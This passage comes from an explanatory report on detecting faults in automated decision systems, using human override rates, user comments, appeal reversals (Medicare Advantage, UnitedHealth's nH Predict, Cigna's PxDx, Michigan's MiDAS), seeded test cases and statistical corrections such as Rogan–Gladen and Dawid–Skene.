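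This fault was easy to notice because the alert was obviously irrelevant to nearly everyone who saw it. A slightly miscalibrated credit score would probably not provoke the same reaction. The hospital staff also had a personal reason to complain, since the alert interrupted their work, whereas an underwriter who sees a wrongly low estimate of risk can simply approve the loan.

Users rarely comment on alerts, and many of their comments don't concern faults. Users commented on 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. In a sample of feedback and comments from the two organizations, about a fifth complained that an alert had appeared inappropriately. A similar share gave an ordinary clinical reason for an override, such as the patient going home that day. This may help explain why the number of comments was such a poor guide in the Boston study.

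Other hospitals get even less useful information from overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that users in two Saudi hospitals entered free text for less than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The most common choice from the menu of reasons was "physician approved override", which doesn't help identify a broken rule.

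### Summaries by language models

Language models make it easier to read comments in bulk. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to summarise 3,919 comments about eight alerts at Vanderbilt. Two physicians summarised the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries without knowing their source.

The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 versus 2.7 out of 5) and about equal in clarity and accuracy. The researchers estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost about $8.

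However, they didn't test whether the summaries helped anyone find a malfunction. They prompted the model for the key reasons clinicians had rejected each alert, and a fault may not be one of the key reasons. If 400 comments say that the patient declined a vaccine and one says that the patient has already had it, a good summary could leave out the one that reveals a data error. An insurer that wants to find faults should instead prompt the model to pick out every comment claiming that the system has a fact wrong. It could then test the model on old comments about faults it has since confirmed.

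### A sharp rise with no software fault

The Mayo Clinic screened its alerts by how often staff overrode them. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides were stable for eight of the 11 and had risen sharply for the other three.

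One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Overrides of this alert jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. A technical team found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. The jump came around the time that the Mayo Clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask. Nurses at that site also felt that the alert wasn't their responsibility, and many of them were new to the job.

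Al Wahsh and colleagues still class this as a malfunction because the alert no longer suited how the hospital worked. They recommended showing it only to infection control staff. A lender could have a similar problem if it changed its lending policy but left an old rule in the software. The rule would run as written, and underwriters would be right to override it.

The Mayo Clinic's figures also show a weakness of the override rate when people override nearly every alert. The average rate was 95.3% for the three rising alerts and 95.0% for the eight stable ones, so the rates alone wouldn't have distinguished the two groups. The rising alerts stood out because the number of overrides had increased. A fraud team that clears 95% of its alerts as false alarms should therefore chart the number of alerts it clears as well as the rate.

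A high override rate doesn't always lead to a repair. Four of the eight stable alerts existed largely to satisfy regulatory requirements, and staff overrode them 86% to 96% of the time.

### Using comments in claims and lending

Insurance claims decisions resemble the hospital alerts more closely than credit or fraud decisions do. Many claims checks are plain rules, and an examiner who overrides one can often state a fact that someone else can verify, such as "this scan is covered".

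Suppose an insurer receives ten claims a day for a covered procedure, and its software has wrongly denied all of them since its first day. If examiners override six of these denials every day, the override rate stays constant and a control chart triggers no alert. If they comment on 2% of their overrides, the insurer will wait about eight working days on average for the first comment about the procedure. If they comment on 20%, the first comment will usually come on the first or second day. Either way, someone has to read the comment and check it against the policy.

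Reviewers' comments are less useful for a credit scorecard. An underwriter can point out that the scorecard missed three late payments, because the credit report lists them. But if the scorecard gives too little weight to debt, or the economy has changed, no single file contains a fact that proves it wrong. In card fraud, comments can reveal only false alarms.

The insurer could require a comment for every override, but the entries from the Saudi hospitals suggest that busy staff might type comments of little use. A separate button for reporting that the system seems wrong, like the one in Allegheny County or the faces on the hospital alerts, may work better. Rubins and colleagues received far fewer messages this way than through override comments, but a larger share of these messages identified something that needed fixing.

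## Appeals and reversals as a second set of verdicts

When an insurer denies a claim, the patient can appeal, often with help from a doctor or hospital, and someone must decide the claim again. A reversal is a second verdict on the case, and it may show that the first examiner accepted a mistake by the software. The override rate would have counted that acceptance as an agreement.

The second reviewer has some advantages over the first. Under US federal rules for employer health plans, the person who decides an appeal can't be the person who denied the claim or their subordinate, and must not defer to the original decision. The patient has a strong reason to look for a mistake and can point it out. Disputed denials are also probably wrong more often than other denials, so the reviewer isn't searching a long queue for a rare error.

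However, like requests for human review of a loan, appeals rarely expose wrongful approvals.

### How many denials were wrong?

The share of appeals that succeed can differ widely from the system's error rate because it covers only the decisions people appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 1% of them, and the insurer reverses 90 of those 100 denials. The reversal rate is 90%, but the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 90, if the 9,900 unappealed denials were all right, to 9,990, if they were all wrong.

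If every appeal reaches the right answer, then with N denials, A appeals and R reversals, the number of wrong denials is between R and N − (A − R). This range is wide when few people appeal.

We can't assume that patients who appeal are typical when estimating how many of the remaining denials are wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the remaining denials would be wrong less often. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, don't understand the notice or decide that a small bill isn't worth the trouble.

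A random audit of the denials that nobody appealed narrows the range. If the insurer re-examines 300 of the 9,900 and finds that 45 (15%) were wrong, it can estimate that about 1,575 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, including the 90 it reversed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,180 to 1,980, much narrower than the range of 90 to 9,990 without the audit.

The share of appealed denials that are reversed can be much higher than the share of all denials that are wrong, as in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover just over half of the people on Medicare. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published a review of 250 randomly chosen prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. About 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials that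 year, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold.

### The latest Medicare Advantage figures

KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

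KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the first figures for 2025, with reversal rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, and KFF weighted each insurer by its enrollment rather than its number of appeals. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that initial decisions improved.

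HHS OIG has more detailed figures from 19 insurers for June 2024, covering care after a hospital stay. The table uses these figures, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), to calculate how many of the denials could have been wrong. The last row uses the 2024 figures for all services.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
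|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |

The 95% reversal rate for skilled nursing is the most striking, but we can't determine from appeals alone whether a fifth of all skilled nursing denials were wrong or nearly all of them. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes only that some patients were initially denied necessary care. It adds that the rate raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

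A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, attributed many denials to missing documents and other administrative problems, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. A reviewer can be right both to deny a request that lacks the therapist's notes and to approve it after the hospital sends them.

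The rules for appeals may also raise the reversal rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and being overruled there can lower the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse the denial themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule applies to long-term care hospitals, where insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials. But insurers have more reason to uphold those denials, because a stay in a long-term care hospital costs Medicare about $43,000 on average, compared with $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility.

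A company-wide reversal rate can hide large differences between types of care. CVS Health reversed 10% of its appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), and more than 80% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over automated denials concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates what care patients will need after leaving hospital. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that manages this care for several insurers. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement, knowing that the tool had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

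The 90% figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the tool's error rate. If both numbers were right, and 0.2% of denials led to an appeal, the reversals would show that at least 0.18% of denials were wrong, but the true share could be as high as 99.98%.

UnitedHealth rejects the allegations. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that owns naviHealth, said the tool helps inform families and care providers about a patient's likely needs, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company also says that only medical directors make these decisions (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*).

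No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two claims based on the insurance contract continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing every stage of appeal before suing, partly because that would have been futile, as Snowbeck reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

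The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's March *Order* (2026) did not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, how UnitedHealth's internal AI board reviewed it, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. In its September *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all the allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class. The case was still in its pre-trial stages, and the plaintiffs' expert evidence was due in October.

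The official figures only partly support the plaintiffs. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for skilled nursing, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. But naviHealth handled half of all requests, and the overall reversal rate was 95%. If people appealed at similar rates everywhere, the reversal rate for denials that naviHealth didn't issue would be about 92%. Something other than nH Predict must explain most of those reversals.

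The high denial rates at other kinds of facility aren't clear evidence against nH Predict either. naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term care hospitals, but a company witness told the court that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for those services. In addition, HHS OIG studied requests for admission, while much of the lawsuit concerns decisions to end coverage during a stay.

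Evidence is missing on how often medical directors departed from the tool's estimate. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) recalled that insurers said all final denials had to come from human reviewers. The subcommittee's earlier investigation documented ways employees may have been pressured to follow the machine's recommendations. If the directors almost never disagreed with the tool, and their denials almost never survived an appeal, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the tool was working.

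### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. If they don't match, a doctor signs the denial. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials at once.

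If these figures are right, the doctors' agreement with PxDx was worthless as a check, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The figures don't show that the denials were wrong. A simple list of matching codes might be right about most of the bills it rejects, and Cigna has published no reversal rate for PxDx denials that would help test this.

According to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna called the resulting lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its reply to the court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", a distinction that matters little for monitoring.

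In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but allowed other parts of the case to proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The judge also accepted that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs and a possible class (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month the two sides asked the court to extend its deadlines, and it has made no finding on how often PxDx was wrong.

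As the dispute over standing illustrates, patients usually can't tell whether software, a doctor or both denied their claim. An insurer can tell only if it records how it made each decision and links that record to any later appeal. Without that link, the insurer can't separate the reversals caused by a faulty rule from its total.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

The clearest evidence of a failure comes from Michigan's unemployment benefits. In October 2013 the state began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraudulent claims. For nearly two years the system could decide on its own that someone had committed fraud. The state could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

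Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that it was wrong in 93% of those the state had re-examined so far. A later, larger review separated the cases by how the agency had decided them:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

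Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate, but that involvement may not have caused all of the difference, because nobody assigned cases to people at random. The 44% error rate with human involvement is also terrible for a process that accuses people of fraud.

The reasons for the reversals help to explain why staff let so many errors through. By May 2017, the agency had checked 14,454 cases from a batch of 28,000 and reversed 47.5% of them. These were probably the cases with human involvement, since the rate is close to 44%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

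For example, someone might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other nine. Averaged over the whole quarter, the wages come to $400 a week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming. A staff member who saw only the averaged wages would have had no reason to object.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method, and the state agency then reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. A reversal therefore meant that the state couldn't support its accusation, but it didn't prove that the person had been honest.

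Appeals had pointed to the problem earlier. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That implies a reversal rate of about 92%, close to what the state found when it re-examined the automated cases. In Medicare Advantage, the reversal rate was about six times the audited error rate. The appeals alone could not have shown that Michigan's reversal rate was the more accurate guide to the error rate.

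A low number of appeals would not have shown that the decisions were right either. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so many of them missed the deadline to appeal. This failure harmed them and also reduced the number of appeals that could have revealed the harm.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automating fraud decisions in August 2015 and said only trained staff would make them. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). A separate $20 million settlement of the main lawsuit received final approval in early 2024. By then the people affected had waited nearly nine years (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

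### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several US states have responded to cases like these by requiring a clinician to make or review medical denials. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or other qualified health professional can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Maryland and Texas passed laws in 2025 that restrict the use of automated systems to make such denials. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Of these laws, Arizona's most directly addresses the kind of review that ProPublica described at Cigna.

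These laws should give insurers a human verdict on every medical denial the laws cover, which would remove one of the gaps in the override rate. But they don't set a minimum time for a review or require insurers to study how often clinicians disagree with the software. They also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, or to Medicare Advantage.

Medicare Advantage rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. Insurers still reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing. This suggests that a clinician's approval of a denial is weak evidence that the denial was right, although missing documents may account for many of the reversals.

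### Which changes in appeals are informative

The reasons for reversals are more useful than the total number. Suppose an insurer decides 200 appeals in one quarter and reverses 80 denials, 60 because of new documents and 20 because the original file already supported the claim. In the next quarter it again reverses 80 of 200, but 40 for each reason. The reversal rate is still 40%, but the number of denials that contradicted the insurer's own file has doubled, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

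Insurers don't have to publish these reasons. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher, told the journalist Patrick Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal, so that people can tell which denials were wrong from the start and which were affected by billing errors or a change in the patient's condition.

The insurer should also record whether a "new" document was new to the company or only to the reviewer. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, according to records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, MiDAS had trouble importing data and often accused people without all the information it needed. If an insurer already holds a patient's therapy notes but its software fails to load them, the appeal exposes a data fault, even if the reviewer codes the notes as new evidence.

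A rising reversal rate is another warning if first-line agreement stays high. If examiners keep upholding 98% of the software's denials for back surgery while the reversal rate on appeal rises from 20% to 60%, the examiners may be missing a new fault. The insurer can then check whether the reversals were based on the same files the examiners saw. If they were, automation bias or too little time to read the files could explain why the examiners agreed with the software.

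Some reversal rates are so high that they have little room to rise, so they give little warning of new failures. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for skilled nursing. In such cases, as with the hospital alerts that staff nearly always overrode, the number of reversals is a better guide than the rate, provided the insurer also counts how many patients those reversals involve. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites a nursing home executive who helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, winning every time, so one patient could add 12 reversals to the total.

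Appeals are also slow, and can take about eight months under the federal rules for employer plans. Recent denials will therefore seem to have led to fewer reversals than older ones. To correct for this, an insurer can group appeals by the date of the original denial and compare the groups at the same age, such as 30 days after denial. It can spot problems even sooner by counting appeals when they arrive instead of waiting for decisions.

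Even then, the insurer needs to separate the appeals by type of claim. Suppose it normally receives 25 appeals a week within 30 days of the denial. A faulty rule then denies 100 valid claims a week for one procedure, and 5% of those patients appeal within 30 days. The total rises only to 30 a week, and a three-sigma chart of the total would take more than half a year on average to raise an alarm. If that procedure normally leads to one appeal a week, a separate chart for it would have about a 70% chance of raising an alarm each week after the first 30 days.

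## Testing the reviewers and confirming an alarm

In the earlier examples, the first team catches 60% of the system's errors and overrules 3% of its correct results. A real insurer won't know either figure unless it tests its examiners. Without these figures, it can't turn an override rate into an error rate, or tell whether a change in the override rate came from the software or from the people checking it.

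### Seeded cases

The most direct way to test reviewers is to put cases with known answers into their queue. For example, an insurer takes an old claim that it knows it should have paid, changes the software's recommendation to a denial, gives the claim a new number and sends it to an examiner. If the examiner overrides the denial, they have caught the error. The insurer can also include cases with correct recommendations to measure how often examiners wrongly override them. Someone has to intercept the verdict on each test case before it triggers a real payment or letter.

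Five seeded errors a day would give 100 results in 20 working days. At nine minutes a claim, they would take 45 minutes a day for a team that reviews 500 claims. If the examiners catch 60 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar exercise, "mystery shopping", in which a firm deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. Airports and forensic laboratories have published much more about such tests than lenders or insurers have.

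### Hidden tests in airports and laboratories

Many airport X-ray machines occasionally add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The machine records whether the screener reacts, and the screener gets immediate feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these pictures to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners detected 88% of projected threat images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. Judging by the ratings, 34% of such images were unrealistic, some because the weapon seemed to pass through another object and others because it lay where no terrorist would put it. The 88% detection rate therefore probably overstates how often screeners would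 find a real weapon. But screeners who do well on these images also do well in a separate certification test, so the scores are still useful for comparing screeners. For an insurer, a fall in the seeded catch rate from 60% to 40% may likewise be more informative than either figure alone.

Seeding can also change how well people perform. Airports use it partly to make threats less rare, because people miss more of what they rarely see. An insurer that added 25 seeded errors a day to the usual 20 real ones would more than double the number of errors its examiners see, so they might catch more of the real ones. The measured catch rate might then hold only while the seeding continued.

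Whether reviewers know they are being tested also matters. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on hidden tests than on announced ones. It also describes how quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center invent cases and submit them as if they came from the police, aiming for these to make up about 5% of casework.

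By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 tests, all satisfactorily. They knew about 40 in advance and recognized 51 of the other 861 as tests. The clues included unusually neat handwriting, consecutive case numbers and fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that people don't normally hold. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. To learn how to make better fakes, the laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges $1 for a wrong guess.

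An insurer can copy old files cheaply, but it still needs people to prepare them as tests. Hundl and colleagues suggest at least two full-time staff for a program like Houston's. These people also make mistakes. In one case they contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. An insurer should therefore have a second person check the answer to a seeded case before counting a miss against an examiner.

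The insurer also has to decide what counts as a catch. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that Houston's examiners never wrongly matched two bullets or cartridge cases and never wrongly ruled out a match, but answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer. The laboratory accepted these answers, partly because it had deliberately made some of the evidence difficult. An insurer faces the same problem when a claims examiner asks for more records instead of deciding. It can count the request as a catch or a miss, provided it counts such requests the same way in real cases.

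### Blind review and double review

In a blind review, the examiner decides without having seen the software's result. The insurer can choose claims for blind review at random and compare them with the rest. If examiners differ from the software on 12% of claims when blind and 5% when they can see its result, seeing the result is probably changing many of their decisions. The insurer can't tell from this comparison whether the changes are for the better. In the earlier experiment with loan specialists, it made no systematic difference whether they saw the software's result before or after deciding, so some firms may find only a small gap.

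Blind review takes longer because the examiner can't start from the problem the software flagged. It is also difficult in card fraud, where analysts know the model flagged every payment in their queue. To blind them, the issuer would have to mix in payments that raised no alert.

In double review, two people judge the same case independently. In some firearms cases, the Houston laboratory hides the first examiner's conclusion from the second. The examiners initially disagreed in 8 of 40 such cases and settled all eight by discussion. A firm can use such disagreements to identify cases that need a closer look, but double review doubles the work and misses any case where both people make the same mistake. As an extreme example, Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time.

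### Expert re-review of a random sample

Senior examiners can also re-read a random sample of finished cases, ideally without seeing the software's result or the first verdict. Unlike seeding, this tests reviewers on errors the system makes, but such errors are rare. If a sample of 100 cases contains two defects, as in another of Jarmak's examples, missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

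It helps to sample overrides and agreements separately. In a normal month, the first team reviews 10,000 claims, overrides 528 and agrees with 9,472. Suppose a senior examiner re-reads 200 of the overrides and finds 91 justified, then re-reads 400 of the agreements and finds seven wrong. Scaled up to the full month, these results suggest the team caught about 240 errors and missed about 166, a catch rate of 59%. But because the estimate of missed errors rests on only seven cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. That range is wider than the one from 100 seeded errors, even though the examiner re-read 400 agreements.

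The same exercise measures the false override rate much better. About 288 of the 528 overrides reversed correct results. There were roughly 9,600 correct results, so the false override rate is 3%, with a likely range of 2.6% to 3.4%. Seeding 1,000 correct results would leave a wider range of about 2.1% to 4.3%. It therefore makes sense to measure the catch rate with seeded errors and the false override rate by re-reading overrides.

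Experts also make mistakes. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests that each detected about 65% of infections. When they treated one of these tests as perfect, they underestimated how well most of the others recognised healthy people. Similarly, if an insurer treats an expert's verdict as correct when the expert has missed an error that an examiner caught, it will record the examiner's correct override as a mistake.

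### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the insurer knows its catch rate (s) and false override rate (f), it can rearrange the override-rate formula to estimate the system's error rate (e) from the override rate (r):

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Researchers now also use it when one AI model grades another's work, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). For an override rate of 7.56%, a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 3%, it gives:

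e = (0.0756 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03) = 8%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes s is greater than f. If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how precisely the tests measure the reviewers. If a test with 100 seeded errors puts the catch rate between 50% and 70%, the error rate could be from about 9.7% down to 6.8%. For the weaker team, which might catch 15 of 100 seeded errors, the range is about 5% to 13.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number.

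When errors are rare, the false override rate matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags one in every 1,000 good items, so about half of the flagged items are false alarms. A card issuer that samples ordinary payments for missed fraud would face the same problem.

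The insurer can combine these uncertainties by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to compare reviews of scientific papers. It redrew the data and the measured accuracy rates 10,000 times and applied the correction each time.

Finding out whether errors have risen takes less information. If the catch rate s and the false override rate f haven't changed, the ratio of the new error rate to the old one doesn't depend on the catch rate. With a false override rate of 3%, a rise in the override rate from 5.28% to 7.56% gives a ratio of (7.56 − 3) / (5.28 − 3) = 2, so errors have doubled. If the false override rate is anywhere between 2.6% and 3.4%, errors have risen by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.2.

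The insurer can keep running seeded tests to check that s and f are stable. If they aren't, it has to correct each period separately, which adds uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two groups separately gave a range of about −15 to +20 percentage points for the difference between their rates, so it was unclear which group had the higher rate.

No correction can help if the reviewers flag nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check marked none of 100 conversations as failures, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. An insurer whose examiners never override the software is in the same position and has to re-read cases to learn anything about its error rate.

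### Faults that nobody seeded

The main objection to seeded cases is that they measure only how well reviewers catch faults that someone thought to include. In the earlier example, AI-written summaries hid a data fault from the team, so it caught only 15% of the new errors and its override rate rose to just 5.76%. If the insurer had seeded only ordinary errors, it would have estimated a catch rate of 60% and an error rate of 4.8%, when the true error rate was 8%.

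*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, proposes detecting this by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. In this example, the examiners miss 62.5% of the real errors and 40% of the seeded ones, so the ratio is about 1.6. A ratio clearly above 1 suggests that the seeded cases are too easy or of the wrong kind. But the insurer still needs experts to re-read real cases to calculate it.

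Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If the first team's examiners recognised one in four seeded errors as tests and caught the rest at their normal rate, their measured catch rate would be 70% instead of 60%. The insurer would then estimate an error rate of 6.8% when the true rate was 8%. Ghanem advises keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly. Errors copied from past incidents are likely to be harder to recognise as tests than made-up ones.

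### Estimating error rates without known answers

Latent-class methods estimate reviewers' accuracy from their verdicts alone. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979. Several reviewers judge each case, and a computer usually starts by treating the majority verdict as correct. It estimates each reviewer's catch and false override rates from those provisional answers, uses the rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

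The Dawid–Skene method can work better than a simple vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve people of varying reliability. With three people judging each item, the method scored 0.882, compared with 0.812 for majority voting. However, real reviewers may all be misled by the same case summary, which the simulation didn't model.

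The Hui–Walter method, from 1980, needs only two reviewers, but they must judge two groups of cases with different error rates. In each group, the probability that both reviewers override a case is:

e × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − e) × f₁ × f₂

Similar formulas give the probabilities that only the first or only the second reviewer overrides the decision. Two groups therefore give six equations, enough to solve for six unknowns: two error rates, two catch rates and two false override rates.

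*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains that the method also assumes each reviewer is equally accurate in both groups and that, among cases with the same true answer, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. An insurer could use dental and hospital claims, but only if each examiner were equally good at both. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* warns that precise estimates need large samples, and suggests improving the estimates with a pilot study of cases whose true answers are known.

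Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, two reviewers each catch 60, and neither makes false overrides. If their catches are independent, both will catch the same 36, and the insurer can correctly estimate the total as 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. But suppose 50 of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60, but they now have 45 in common, so the estimate falls to 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, which is 20 too low. The estimate would also leave out any errors that neither reviewer could see.

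Medical tests have the same weakness. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, two tests may share mistakes because they work in a similar way or because both detect severe cases more easily.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if there is no limit on how far reviewers share mistakes, and no outside evidence of their accuracy, their verdicts are consistent with any error rate from 0% to 100%. Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem. The paper concerns AI models, but the mathematics is the same for people. Statisticians can include shared mistakes in the calculation, and Keddie and colleagues recommend doing so even when it is uncertain whether reviewers share any. But Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent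 Class Analysis*, found that this can leave more unknowns than the data can determine.

With seeded cases, reviewers' mistakes don't have to be independent. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a correction based on known accuracy rates works even when reviewers share mistakes, as long as those rates apply to the cases being corrected. Even rough limits on the rates can put a range on the error rate. Suppose the insurer is confident only that s is at least 50% and f is at most 3.4%. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, an override rate of 7.56% then means an error rate between 4.3% and 15.1%, while the normal override rate of 5.28% means one between 1.9% and 10.6%. The ranges overlap, so these limits alone don't prove that errors have risen.

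### Do reviewers know anything the model doesn't?

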